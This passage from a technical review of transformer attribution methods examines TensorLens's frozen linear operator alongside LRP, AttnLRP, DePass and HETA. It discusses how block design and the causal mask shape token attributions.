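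### The error bound

Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the frozen model when the input moves from x to x + ε. Since T x + b = f(x), the difference between the frozen and the real model is

T(x + ε) + b − f(x + ε) = Tε − [f(x + ε) − f(x)]

The triangle inequality states that a difference of two vectors is never longer than their lengths combined. The error is therefore at most

‖T‖ · ‖ε‖ + ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖

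where ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can lengthen a vector. Both terms shrink to zero with ε, because the model is continuous. The bound thus establishes that the frozen model is nearly right for inputs that are close enough to the original.

It does not establish first-order accuracy, which would require the error to shrink faster than ε. The derivative has this property and T in general does not, as Swish at z = 2 illustrates:

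| Change in z | Error with the ratio | Error with the tangent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.0021 | 0.0000025 |

A step one tenth as large cuts the ratio's error to a tenth and the tangent's to roughly a hundredth.

The proof uses only the fact that T is exact at x, so the matrix M satisfies the same kind of bound. An even cruder predictor that always returns the original output f(x) has error ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖, which is only the second term of the bound. The guarantee for T is therefore no better than what one gets by ignoring the change in the input.

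Atad and colleagues also bound ‖T‖ itself in terms of the model's weights and the smallest variance that enters each normalisation. The bound is a product of one factor per block, so it can grow exponentially with depth. They argue that methods which leave out some of the model's parameters generally have no such bound or a much looser one. Even if they are right, the proposition gives no reason to trust T on a new input. Golden observed that the near-exact match held only at the input for which the matrices were computed, not at nearby inputs.

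### A test on new inputs

In one experiment, Atad and colleagues did apply T to inputs other than those it was derived from. The experiment concerns relations, such as the one between the subject "teacher" and the object "school" in "A teacher typically works at a school". Evan Hernandez and co-workers had already shown in 2024 that a single linear function can often map a language model's representation of a subject to the right object. They built this function from the derivative of the model's output with respect to the subject token.

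For each relation, Atad and colleagues averaged T and the bias term over three example sentences, using the causal model Pythia-1B. They applied the averaged map to sentences with new subjects and counted how often its top-ranked object matched the model's, repeating the test over six random splits of the examples. The averaged map did better than the derivative-based one on most relations. On some relations, such as the one between occupations and ages, both were close to random guessing.

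This is better evidence than the error bound that T captures something that carries over between inputs, but the test was easy. The sentences for each relation had the same number of tokens, and the correct object had to be among the model's 20 most likely words. A frozen map should do best when the attention pattern that suits one sentence also suits the next, which is likely when only the subject changes. The comparison may also have favoured T, because Hernandez and co-workers designed their method for vectors from an intermediate layer, but Atad and colleagues applied it to the input embeddings to match their own method. The experiment doesn't show whether the result holds for masked models or vision transformers.

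### The class score is a form of LRP

The class-specific score of TensorLens, w · Tᵢⱼ xⱼ, matches an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), first developed for image classifiers. LRP starts from a logit and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the amount passed back so far, called relevance, among the layer's inputs.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) sets out the LRP rules for transformers. A linear layer computes zₖ as a sum of terms xᵢ wᵢₖ plus a bias, and LRP divides the relevance of zₖ in proportion to these terms. At an activation function, the identity rule passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged. Ameen Ali and co-workers (2022) proposed a version that treats the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants, so attention and normalisation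 follow the rule for linear layers.

To compare these rules with T, write the relevance of any number z in the network as g · z. At a linear layer, the input xᵢ receives

Rᵢ = Σₖ (xᵢ wᵢₖ / zₖ) · gₖ zₖ = xᵢ · Σₖ wᵢₖ gₖ

so its coefficient is Σₖ wᵢₖ gₖ. This is how an ordinary gradient passes backwards through a linear layer. At an activation function with output φ(z) and coefficient g, the identity rule gives the input a relevance of g · φ(z). This equals g · (φ(z)/z) · z, so the new coefficient is the old one multiplied by φ(z)/z, the very ratio that TensorLens freezes. The coefficients are therefore the gradient of the logit in the frozen model. Adding up coefficient times input over the D entries of token j gives w · Tᵢⱼ xⱼ.

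The example with one number per token confirms this. With an output weight of 1, the relevance at the output is 8.25. The feed-forward layer and its residual connection pass all of it back to the value 5.5. Attention supplied 3.5 of that value and the residual connection around attention supplied 2, so they receive 5.25 and 3 of the relevance. Attention's 5.25 is divided between the two tokens in the ratio 0.5 to 3, which gives them 0.75 and 4.5. The second token also receives the 3 from the residual connection, so the final scores are 0.75 and 7.5, the same as those of T.

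Biases absorb some relevance, so the token scores add up to the logit only if the biases are zero, as with the class projection. The two methods agree on standard blocks, except that implementations of LRP add a tiny number to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero. Tests of this form of LRP therefore also test the class-specific T. Arras and colleagues ran this form on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, and they report that an implementation for complete transformers has existed since 2023. TensorLens adds the whole map, along with the norm and input-output scores derived from it.

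### Giving credit to attention weights

AttnLRP, introduced by Reduan Achtibat and co-workers in 2024, propagates relevance through the attention weights instead of holding them constant. When the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. The weight's half passes through the softmax to the attention scores, then to the queries and keys. At the softmax, each score receives relevance equal to the score times the gradient. This step does not preserve total relevance. Arras and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output resembles a bias.

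*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) gives queries and keys more credit. It treats both attention and feed-forward layers as lookups, in which scores select among stored values. In attention the values come from tokens, and in a feed-forward layer they are fixed columns of the second weight matrix. Freezing all selections turns the model into a linear graph of components, and the paper's algorithm, UNPACK, passes credit backwards along the graph's edges. At each attention head, it splits the credit equally among whatever produced the value, the key and the query.

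Applied to the head that answered "8", the rules give very different results:

| Rule | Credit through the value of "8" | Credit through the query and keys | Lost at the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, or LRP with constant attention weights | 9.82 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 4.91 | 0.35 | 4.56 |
| Lookup graph | 3.27 | 6.55 | 0 |

AttnLRP passes so little to the query and keys because the attention weight on "8" is already close to 1. A slightly higher score would hardly change the weight, so the gradient is small, even though a completely different key would change the answer. The lookup graph avoids this problem, but it assigns two thirds to the query and keys by convention, and would do the same if the head attended to "8" for a reason unrelated to colours.

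Chen and colleagues compared the rules on a documented mechanism in GPT-2 small, a causal model. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model predicts "Alice". Some heads copy a name to the output, and others detect that "Bob" has occurred twice and alter the copying heads' queries so that those heads avoid "Bob". The second "Bob" therefore acts partly by changing where the model attends. To test whether attributions reflect this, Chen and colleagues measured the credit that the second "Bob" gets towards predicting "Bob" and compared it with prompts in which no name repeats. Their index is 0 if the credit is as high as for a name that nothing suppresses, and 1 if it falls to the level of an unrelated name in that position. The index was 0.67 for LRP with constant attention weights, 0.89 for AttnLRP and 1.09 for the lookup graph.

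Frozen attention therefore hides only some of the suppression, since part of the signal also travels through values. Chen and colleagues point out that this index has no ground truth, so a higher number does not mean a method is better.

They also found that a component can receive large credit without playing a role in the task. When they replaced the prompts with controls that had no repeated name, the heads known to belong to the mechanism appeared much less often among the credited components. Components in the first layer still received credit, much as a bias would. Telling the two kinds of component apart required matched control prompts, which are not available for every task.

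*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also sends credit through queries, keys and values, but with adjustable weights that add up to one. Like AttnLRP, it uses a gradient-based approximation for the softmax, so total credit isn't preserved. It needs one forward and one backward pass.

### Other treatments of feed-forward layers

ALTI-Logit, which Javier Ferrando and co-workers published in 2023, freezes attention and normalisation but stops at feed-forward layers. It splits the logit into the amounts that each attention and feed-forward layer added, then traces only the attention layers' amounts back to the input tokens. In the example with one number per token, 2.75 of the 8.25 stays with the feed-forward layer, and the tokens get 0.5 and 5. Stopping there avoids any arbitrary rule for the activation function, but the token scores explain only part of the logit.

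*DePass* (short for "decomposed forward pass"; Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces feed-forward layers back to tokens using a different rule from TensorLens. It splits every vector into one component per input token and carries the components through the model with attention weights frozen. At each neuron (one entry of the widened vector in a feed-forward layer), it measures how much each component added to the neuron's input, applies a softmax to these amounts, and divides the neuron's output in the resulting proportions.

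The shares DePass assigns are always positive. For the Swish neuron that received 3 from one token and −1 from another, DePass gives the tokens 1.73 and 0.03 of the output, while the ratio rule gives them 2.64 and −0.88. The second token lowered the neuron's output but gets a small positive credit for it. The result also depends on how finely the input is divided. In one of the paper's examples, the word "Catalonia" is two tokens, which score 6.16 and 1.27 separately. If the method treats them as one component from the start, the word scores 6.38 instead of their sum, 7.43. With T, a word's score is always the sum of its tokens' scores.

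Hong and colleagues concede that the softmax is a heuristic, but it outperformed a linear split that appears to match the ratio rule when they tested both on Llama-2-7B-chat with factual prompts. Removing the 10% of tokens that each rule ranked highest changed the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% with the softmax and 59.4% with the linear split, where a larger change is better. Keeping only the top half of the tokens changed it by 81.6% with the softmax and 92.3% with the linear split, where a smaller change is better. Both rules reproduce the output exactly, so this is direct evidence that the arbitrary part of the decomposition affects which tokens rank highest.

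DePass did worse than another method in one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. Jantsch and colleagues tested it against their own method, measuring how much probability remained when only the top-ranked tokens were kept, minus how much remained when those tokens were removed. On factual prompts, their method scored 28.1 and DePass scored 16.3. On film reviews, their method scored 30.2 and DePass scored −15.8, below the 1.5 scored by a random ranking. The two methods treat both attention and feed-forward layers differently, so we can't attribute the gap only to how they credit queries and keys.

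### Second-order terms

HETA, short for Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution, gives up on dividing the output into shares. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that linear approximations miss nonlinear effects in causal models, because an output can have a gradient near zero and still change a good deal under a larger change of input. Their score for token i is

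Mᵢ · (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is a version of attention rollout that follows only paths ending at the predicted position and accounts for the size of the value vectors. Sᵢ measures the second derivatives of the target word's log probability with respect to the token's embedding. Iᵢ is the change in the predicted distribution when the token is masked. β and γ are adjustable weights. The scores are never negative and don't add up to the logit.

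Of the three ingredients, masking most directly addresses the steering that T leaves out, because it lets the attention weights change. The second derivatives are less suited to this because HETA uses only those within one token's embedding, and a match between a query and a key involves two tokens. Second derivatives also don't solve the problem of flat gradients in general. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function log(1 + eᶻ) at very negative z, but at z = −10 its first and second derivatives are both about 0.00005.

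Pramanik and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested HETA on four causal models: GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5. In one test, each input joined part of a story to a scientific passage that answered a question. They scored each method by the credit it gave the relevant science tokens minus the credit it gave the story, with all credit adding up to one. They report scores between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA, higher than every other method they compared. But non-negative credits that add up to one cannot differ by more than one, so these scores do not fit the stated definition. The comparison did not include TensorLens, LRP or AttnLRP.

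### Which families the rules have reached

Most of these alternatives come from work on causal models:

| Method | Attention weights | Feed-forward layers | Families tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorLens | frozen | ratio | causal, masked, vision |
| AttnLRP | receive half the credit | identity rule, equal to the ratio | causal, masked, vision |
| ALTI-Logit | frozen | keep their own share | causal |
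| DePass | frozen | softmax over tokens | causal |
| Lookup graph | frozen, but two thirds of the credit goes to queries and keys | shares of each neuron's input | causal |
| HETA | rollout, combined with masking | no separate rule | causal |

DePass's equations would work without a causal mask, but Hong and colleagues tested them only on Llama and Qwen models. ALTI-Logit and the lookup graph are harder to apply to BERT, because it normalises after each residual addition instead of before each layer. Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit from GPT-2 and similar models to Llama, but left out BERT because it would have required a substantial redesign. Chen and colleagues also say that models like BERT need a different treatment, which they have not tested.

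## Block designs that change the formula

The factors of T depend on how a model's blocks are built. Engineers make most of those choices independently of the causal mask and of the kind of input, as six well-known models illustrate:

| Model | Family | Normalisation | Feed-forward layer | Biases in the blocks | Position code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | causal | before each layer, LayerNorm | ordinary | yes | learned vectors |
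| Pythia | causal | before each layer, LayerNorm | ordinary, parallel to attention | yes | rotary |
| Llama 3 | causal | before each layer, RMSNorm | gated | no | rotary |
| BERT | masked | after each addition, LayerNorm | ordinary | yes | learned vectors |
| ModernBERT | masked | before each layer, LayerNorm | gated | no | rotary |
| ViT-Base | vision | before each layer, LayerNorm | ordinary | yes | learned vectors |

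GPT-2 and ViT-Base match in every column except family, although one continues text and the other classifies images. ModernBERT has a gated feed-forward layer, no biases and rotary position embeddings, like Llama 3 and unlike BERT. If attributions for BERT and Llama 3 differ, these design differences may be the cause, rather than the mask or the training task.

### Normalisation before or after each layer

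BERT kept the original design, which normalises after each residual addition. GPT-2, ViT, ModernBERT and Llama normalise the input of each layer instead and leave the residual connection alone. Atad and colleagues give the operator for both kinds of block:

- after: Tₙ = T_norm2 · (T_ff + I) · T_norm1 · (T_att + I)
- before: Tₙ = (I + T_ff · T_norm2) · (I + T_att · T_norm1)

Models of the second kind usually normalise once more after the last block, which adds one factor at the left end of T.

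The placement of normalisation matters most for the direct route, which carries a token's embedding to its own output through residual connections alone. If normalisation comes before each layer, this route is the identity I in every block, so the embedding reaches the final normalisation unchanged. In BERT, two normalisations per block rescale the embedding along this route.

A model with 12 blocks has 24 residual additions. Suppose the embedding and every layer's output are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, and the learned scales are 1. With normalisation after each addition, the sum of two such vectors has a standard deviation of √2, so each normalisation divides the embedding's part by √2. After 24 normalisations, 1/4096 of the embedding is left. With normalisation before each layer, the embedding and the 24 layer outputs add up to a vector with a standard deviation of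 5, so the final normalisation leaves one fifth of the embedding.

Trained models will not fit these assumptions closely, and a token's information can also return to its own position through attention. Other things being equal, though, we should expect T to give the readout token's own embedding a larger share in GPT-2 than in BERT.

OLMo 2 normalises the output of each layer just before the addition, which turns T_att · T_norm1 into T_norm1 · T_att. Gemma 3 normalises both the input and the output of each layer. Golden reproduced the outputs of both models with a frozen forward pass.

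### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

BERT, GPT-2 and ViT use LayerNorm, which centres each vector by subtracting its mean. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which skips this step and divides by the root mean square of the entries, rᵢ, instead of the standard deviation. The block for token i becomes

(T_norm)ᵢᵢ = (1/rᵢ) · diag(γ)

RMSNorm drops the centring matrix C, so the operator no longer mixes channels. This affects any token that adds the same amount to every channel. Suppose two tokens supply (3, 3) and (2, −2), summing to (5, 1). LayerNorm turns the sum into (1, −1), all of which comes from the second token because centring reduces (3, 3) to zero. RMSNorm divides the sum by about 3.61, so the first token contributes (0.83, 0.83), which is larger than the second token's (0.55, −0.55). RMSNorm also has no learned shift in these models, which removes one source of bias.

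### Parallel branches and shared values

In Pythia and Phi-1.5, attention and the feed-forward layer both read the block's input, and the model adds their outputs together:

Tₙ = I + T_att · T_norm1 + T_ff · T_norm2

Expanding the usual sequential block gives the same three terms and a fourth, T_ff · T_norm2 · T_att · T_norm1. This term represents the feed-forward layer processing information that attention in the same block has moved from other tokens. In a parallel block, that information doesn't reach a feed-forward layer until the next block.

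In the example with one number per token, the sequential block's output was 8.25, and the first token supplied 0.75 of it, or 9%. If the feed-forward layer reads the second token's input of 2 instead of the sum of 5.5, it adds 1. The output is then 2 + 3.5 + 1 = 6.5, and the first token supplies 0.5 of it, or 8%, entirely through attention.

The change is easy to make in T but not in every older method. GlobEnc (Ali Modarressi and co-workers, 2022) adds a block's second normalisation to attention-based scores and requires the two layers to run in sequence. Atad and colleagues could not apply it to Pythia or Phi-1.5, so their comparisons on these models have six baselines instead of eight.

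Grouped-query attention changes less. To save memory when generating text, several heads share one set of keys and values. In Llama 3.2 1B, each set serves four heads. If g(h) is the group of head h, the operator is

T_att = Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ Wʰ_O W_V^g(h)

In grouped-query attention, the heads in a group extract the same information from each token, but each has its own attention weights and output matrix. The contributions keep their meaning, and only the implementation needs adapting. Arras and colleagues, for instance, had to adapt ALTI-Logit to grouped-query attention and RMSNorm to run it on Llama.

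### Gated feed-forward layers

An ordinary feed-forward layer widens a token's vector once. A gated layer widens it twice, with separate matrices, applies the activation function φ to one of the results and multiplies the two entry by entry:

FF(x) = W_D · (φ(W_G x) ⊙ W_U x)

Engineers call W_G x the gate, W_U x the up branch, and W_D the down matrix, which restores the vector's original length. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer tried several such layers in transformers in 2020 and that the two best-known versions did better than ordinary layers. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen use SwiGLU, in which φ is Swish. ModernBERT uses GeGLU, in which φ is GELU, and so does Gemma, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

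The ratio φ(z)/z deals with the activation function but not with the multiplication. Let a be one entry of W_G x and u the matching entry of W_U x. Both factors of the neuron's output φ(a) · u depend on the input, so at least one has to be held constant to get a linear map.

Suppose that a = 2 comes entirely from token A and u = 3 entirely from token B. Swish(2) is 1.76, so the neuron's output is 5.28. There are at least three ways to divide it:

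| Rule | Feed-forward block | Token A, in the gate | Token B, in the up branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gate | W_D · diag(φ(a)) · W_U | 0 | 5.28 |
| Freeze the up branch | W_D · diag(u · φ(a)/a) · W_G | 5.28 | 0 |
| Split the credit equally | half of each block above | 2.64 | 2.64 |

All three reproduce the output exactly, so Golden's reconstruction check cannot be used to choose between them. Removing either token would reduce the output from 5.28 to zero. These two effects add up to twice the output, so no division of 5.28 can match both, but the equal split at least ranks the tokens equally.

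Golden freezes the gate in Llama's SwiGLU layers, including its activation, and credits only the up branch. This is consistent with freezing attention weights, since in both cases credit goes to the tokens that supply content and not to those that regulate it. LXT, the software toolbox for AttnLRP, splits the credit equally between the two branches, so on Llama, AttnLRP and Golden's map differ in the feed-forward layers as well as in attention. On any gated model, TensorLens's class score matches LRP only if both use the same rule for the gate.

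Some evidence suggests that the two branches have different roles. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examines how small language models represent whether a statement is true. Their feed-forward layers partly erode this signal, and in every gated model tested, holding the up branch fixed recovered two to eight times as much of the signal as holding the gate fixed. This fits the idea that the up branch carries the content and the gate controls how much of it passes. But the result covers only one kind of information, and a gate that opens only for a particular word can still be the reason for an output.

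How TensorLens handles Llama is unclear. Atad and colleagues derive a feed-forward formula only for the ordinary layer, yet they tested Gemma 3 and ModernBERT, which have gated layers, and their code's readme lists Llama as supported. Neither the paper nor the readme states which branch is frozen. The paper describes storing the feed-forward "activations" of the original run, which is consistent with freezing the gate, as Golden does, but also with storing ratios. Without this detail, one can't tell whether a low score for a token in these models means that it had little effect or that it acted through the gate.

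Some methods avoid the problem by stopping at the neurons. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* writes the output of a gated layer as a sum over neurons, which is exact however the gate is treated. The ambiguity arises when a method continues from the neurons back to the tokens.

### Biases

The block design, rather than the model family, also determines whether a bias term is left over. GPT-2, BERT and ViT blocks leave one, while Llama 3 and ModernBERT blocks do not.

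Atad and colleagues left out the bias term in their perturbation tests but included it in their experiment on relations, where they needed to predict the output accurately. Leaving it out does not affect the ranking of tokens by class score, because each token's contribution stays the same as long as the attention weights, standard deviations and ratios come from the real run. However, it hides how much of the logit no token accounts for, and they do not report that amount.

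The class-agnostic score is more sensitive to the bias, because it is the dot product of each contribution with the output vector y, which includes the bias. Suppose two tokens contribute (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the bias term is (5, 0), so that y = (6, 2). The tokens score 6 and 4. Without the bias, y would be (1, 2) and the scores would be 1 and 4, which reverses the ranking. So in BERT or ViT, a token can score highly because its contribution points in the same direction as the bias, which cannot happen in Llama 3. Subtracting the bias term from y before taking the dot products would remove this difference.

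### Position codes

BERT, GPT-2 and the original ViT add a learned position vector pⱼ to the embedding eⱼ of each token. Since T is linear, the contribution of the token splits exactly into two parts:

Tᵢⱼ xⱼ = Tᵢⱼ eⱼ + Tᵢⱼ pⱼ

BERT normalises the sum of its embeddings before the first block, so the standard deviation used in that step has to be frozen as well. TensorLens does not separate a word's contribution from that of its position vector. If the word contributes 0.5 of a logit and the position vector contributes 1.5, the token gets a score of 2, and a heat map highlights the word strongly even though most of the score comes from its position.

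With rotary codes, the model groups the entries of each query and key into pairs at every layer and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle does not change their dot product, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the tokens. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) lists Pythia, LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma among the models with rotary codes, along with SAM 2, which finds objects in images and video. ALiBi, another position code, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance.

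Both codes act only on the attention weights, which T holds constant, so position gets no credit. Learned position vectors get credit only for what the model passes on through values and residual connections. A BERT head can also use them to find the previous token, but that effect is in the frozen weights and isn't counted. When GPT-2 is compared with Llama 3, therefore, only GPT-2's scores include any credit for position.

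#### Credit for position in LRP

Bakish and colleagues changed LRP so that it also assigns relevance to position. They treat the input as pairs of a token and its position, with a separate position input for every layer. For both learned position vectors and the original transformer's fixed sine and cosine vectors, they divide the relevance of each entry of eⱼ + pⱼ between the two terms in proportion to their values. If the attention weights are constant, the position's share of a logit is w · Tᵢⱼ pⱼ, as in the split above.

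The rule for rotary codes starts from AttnLRP, which passes relevance through the attention weights to the rotated queries and keys. At each layer, half the relevance of a token's query and half that of its key go to the token's position. TensorLens would have to give up frozen attention weights to adopt this rule. A token's final score adds up the positive amounts for its embedding and for its position at every layer and leaves out the negative ones, so it cannot show that a token counted against the prediction, and the scores do not add up to the logit.

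One of the arguments for the change fails for standard attention. Bakish and colleagues describe a tiny causal model with ALiBi in which the query, key and value matrices are all zero and the values are just a bias. Existing LRP rules give both of its tokens a score of zero, although the output supposedly depends on position. But the calculation omits the softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to one. The output therefore equals the bias regardless of the tokens' positions, and zero is the correct score.

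The experimental case is better. The following results come from a test that builds up the input from the highest-ranked tokens and measures how far the model's output is from the original, so lower numbers are better:

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 66.40 | 61.01 | 61.29 |
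| Llama 3 8B, next word | 41.70 | 40.54 | 40.47 |

Scores from position alone beat AttnLRP in every row and beat the combined method in two. Bakish and colleagues report that their method cut the error for TinyLlama by 51%, but that figure is for position alone, and the combined method cut it by 39%.

It is doubtful that these gains come from position. The rotary rule gives position half the relevance of the query and key even if the head matched them purely by content. "Position only" may therefore measure which tokens influenced attention, whether through position or content. How the scores are added up also matters. When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate positive sums for each layer, their method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures for LLaMA 2 7B.

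The vision experiments used DeiT, a ViT trained on a smaller set of images. It has learned position vectors, and the division between content and position is less arbitrary there. Position received 17% of the relevance in the tiny model, 22% in the small one and 9% in the base one. The new scores improved results by about 4 points on average in the test that removes the lowest-ranked patches first, which should leave the prediction intact. They did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons when the highest-ranked patches were removed first, which should destroy the prediction quickly. They also matched the outlines of objects slightly better, with an average overlap of 51.4% instead of 50.1% for the base model. Relevance from position tended to cover whole objects, whereas AttnLRP picked out a few patches, such as a bird's beak.

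### Mixture-of-experts layers

Some large models replace the feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and the model runs only the few with the highest scores, weighting their outputs by numbers ρ derived from those scores. If we freeze both the selection and the weights, the block for token i is

(T_ff)ᵢᵢ = Σₑ ρᵢₑ · (T_ff,ₑ)ᵢᵢ

where the sum covers the selected experts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that splitting each block's output into its components remained exact, to within 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, in two Granite models with experts. The experts in these models are gated, so the question of which branch to freeze comes up again within each one. Routing adds another kind of steering that T leaves out, since a token that caused the model to choose a particular expert gets no credit for the choice.

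Routing also weakens the error bound that Atad and colleagues proved. The bound is useful near the original input only because an ordinary transformer is continuous, but when two experts are nearly tied, a tiny change in the input can swap one for the other and make the output jump. Rounding errors can have the same effect. *Special Cases*, a documentation page for the unrelated TransformerLens library, warns that small errors can grow greatly when a different expert is selected. In tests on Mixtral in half precision, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of around 0.002. A frozen forward pass should therefore store which experts the original run selected instead of running the router again. Atad and colleagues didn't test any models with experts, so TensorLens attributions remain untested on this design.

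## What the causal mask does to the attributions

Block designs vary within each family, but the causal mask distinguishes causal transformers from masked and vision transformers. The mask appears in T only as zeros among the attention weights, and the positions of those zeros determine most of its effects on the attributions.

### Zeros above the diagonal

Block (i, j) of the attention operator is a sum over heads, and each term contains the weight that token i gives to token j. A causal mask makes that weight zero whenever j comes after i, so every block above the diagonal is zero and the operator is block lower-triangular. Normalisation, feed-forward layers and residual connections have blocks only on the diagonal, so adding them changes nothing above it. The product of two block lower-triangular matrices P and Q is also block lower-triangular, because its block (i, j) is Σₖ Pᵢₖ Qₖⱼ, and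 a term in this sum can be non-zero only if j ≤ k ≤ i. T consists of such sums and products, so it is block lower-triangular at any depth.

In "the key to the cabinets", "cabinets" therefore contributes exactly zero to the output at "key". We can trust this zero more than other zeros in T, because a later token can't affect an earlier output at all. Elsewhere, a zero may belong to a token that changed the attention weights without supplying content, like "blue" in the lookup example.

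Because of the causal mask, appending text also leaves earlier attributions unchanged. The attention weights, standard deviations and activation ratios at the first i tokens depend only on those tokens, so new text adds rows and columns to T without changing the existing blocks. In BERT, adding one word at the end can change every attention weight and therefore every block.

For the same reason, a single forward pass over a finished answer records the numbers to be frozen for every position. One backward pass per position then gives the class scores. Row i of T explains the prediction of token i + 1 from the text up to token i. A masked model needs a separate forward pass for each word to be predicted, because each new [MASK] changes the input.

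In a product of block lower-triangular matrices, each diagonal block is the product of the corresponding diagonal blocks of the factors. A token in a causal model therefore contributes to its own output only along routes that never leave its position, whereas in BERT its information can also travel to another token and come back. No other token contributes to the first token's output, so a [CLS] token at the front, where BERT has it, would be useless in a causal model.

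### Three tokens and two layers

The last token can attend to the whole input, so the mask removes none of its attention weights. In a model with only one block, removing the mask doesn't change the last row of T. The mask starts to affect that row in the second block, where the last token attends to vectors that the first block has already mixed.

Suppose there are three tokens and two attention layers that simply copy whole vectors, and that each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. With a causal mask, both layers have the attention matrix

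| | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To token 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| To token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first token can reach the third position by three routes. It can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move to position 3 in the second (1 × 1/3), move to position 2 and then to position 3 (1/2 × 1/3), or move to position 3 in the first layer and stay there (1/3 × 1/3). These products add up to 11/18. Token 2 has two routes, which total 5/18, and token 3 has one, with a weight of 2/18.

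The next table compares this with the same model without a mask. It also gives the shares when each layer mixes its attention output half and half with the residual connection, as attention rollout assumes:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, attention only | 11/18 (61%) | 5/18 (28%) | 2/18 (11%) |
| No mask, attention only | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Causal, with residual connections | 23/72 (32%) | 17/72 (24%) | 32/72 (44%) |
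| No mask, with residual connections | 1/4 (25%) | 1/4 (25%) | 1/2 (50%) |

The last token's attention weights are 1/3 each in all four cases, and the content of the tokens has no effect. The mask alone shifts the shares towards the start of the sequence. Residual connections favour the readout token with or without a mask, so the shares in a causal model with residual connections form a U shape, with the smallest share at the middle token.

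The number of routes grows quickly with depth. Count a route by the positions it visits after each block, ignoring which heads it uses. In a causal model with N blocks, the positions between source s and target t can never decrease, which leaves

C(t − s + N − 1, N − 1)

routes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Without a mask, each of the N − 1 intermediate stops can be any of the L tokens, so every source has L^(N−1) routes. For a causal model with 28 layers, Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, give 28 routes from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Only one route leads from the last token to itself.

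### Theorems about depth

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without position codes, the first token's share of every output tends to 1 as layers are added, while the shares of all other tokens shrink exponentially. The proof covers networks with one attention head per layer and no residual connections, feed-forward layers or normalisation. It assumes that the query and key matrices, and the products of the value matrices, stay below some fixed size at every depth.

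We can see why by following a random walk backwards through the network from the readout position. At each layer, the walk moves to a token with probability equal to its attention weight. The probability that it ends at input token j is token j's share in the product of the attention matrices. Under a causal mask, the walk can only stay where it is or move to an earlier token. The assumptions keep the weight of every visible token above a fixed minimum, so the walk eventually reaches the first token. It then stays there, because the first token can attend only to itself. In the three-token example, a third layer raises the first token's share from 61% to 79%.

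Other masks change where the walk gets trapped. In some models, each token sees only a sliding window of itself and the w − 1 tokens before it. Wu and colleagues show that the first token's share still tends to 1 with depth, but more slowly for narrower windows. At a finite depth, a window also puts extra zeros in T, because information moves at most w − 1 positions per block. In a model with 24 blocks and a window of 512 tokens, tokens more than 12,264 positions back contribute exactly zero.

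With a prefix mask, the first K tokens attend to one another in both directions, and the tokens after them follow the causal rule. The walk then ends in the prefix. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the prefix tokens together receive the whole share and each keeps at least a fixed positive amount. If the prefix is the entire input, the model has no mask, and no single position receives the whole share.

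Models with a prefix mask process an image or a prompt in both directions and then generate their answer from left to right. The blocks of T among the K prefix tokens can all be non-zero, as in BERT or ViT, while the rest of T is lower-triangular. The generated answer never changes the attributions within the prefix. Rewording a question about an image changes the vectors at the image patches if the prefix contains both the image and the question, but not if it contains only the image and the question follows. If ordinary causal text comes before the image, the backward walk can leave the image for that text, so the first text token dominates the attributions again.

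Position codes can offset the pull towards the start. For ALiBi with a penalty of m per position of distance, Wu and colleagues find that after t + 1 layers the share of a token x positions back is, up to constant factors,

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

The first factor is the number of routes and the second is the penalty for distance. The product is largest at about x = t / (eᵐ − 1). With 28 layers and m = 0.5, for example, the peak is about 42 tokens back. Adding layers moves the peak further back, and a stronger penalty moves it closer.

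Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to look up an item among eight item–label pairs. Deeper networks favoured early positions more, although the matching item was equally likely to be in any position in the training data. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real language models do not collapse onto the first token as the theorem predicts.

### What residual connections change

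Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace this discrepancy to the missing residual connections. They write each layer as

(1 − λₙ) I + λₙ Aₙ

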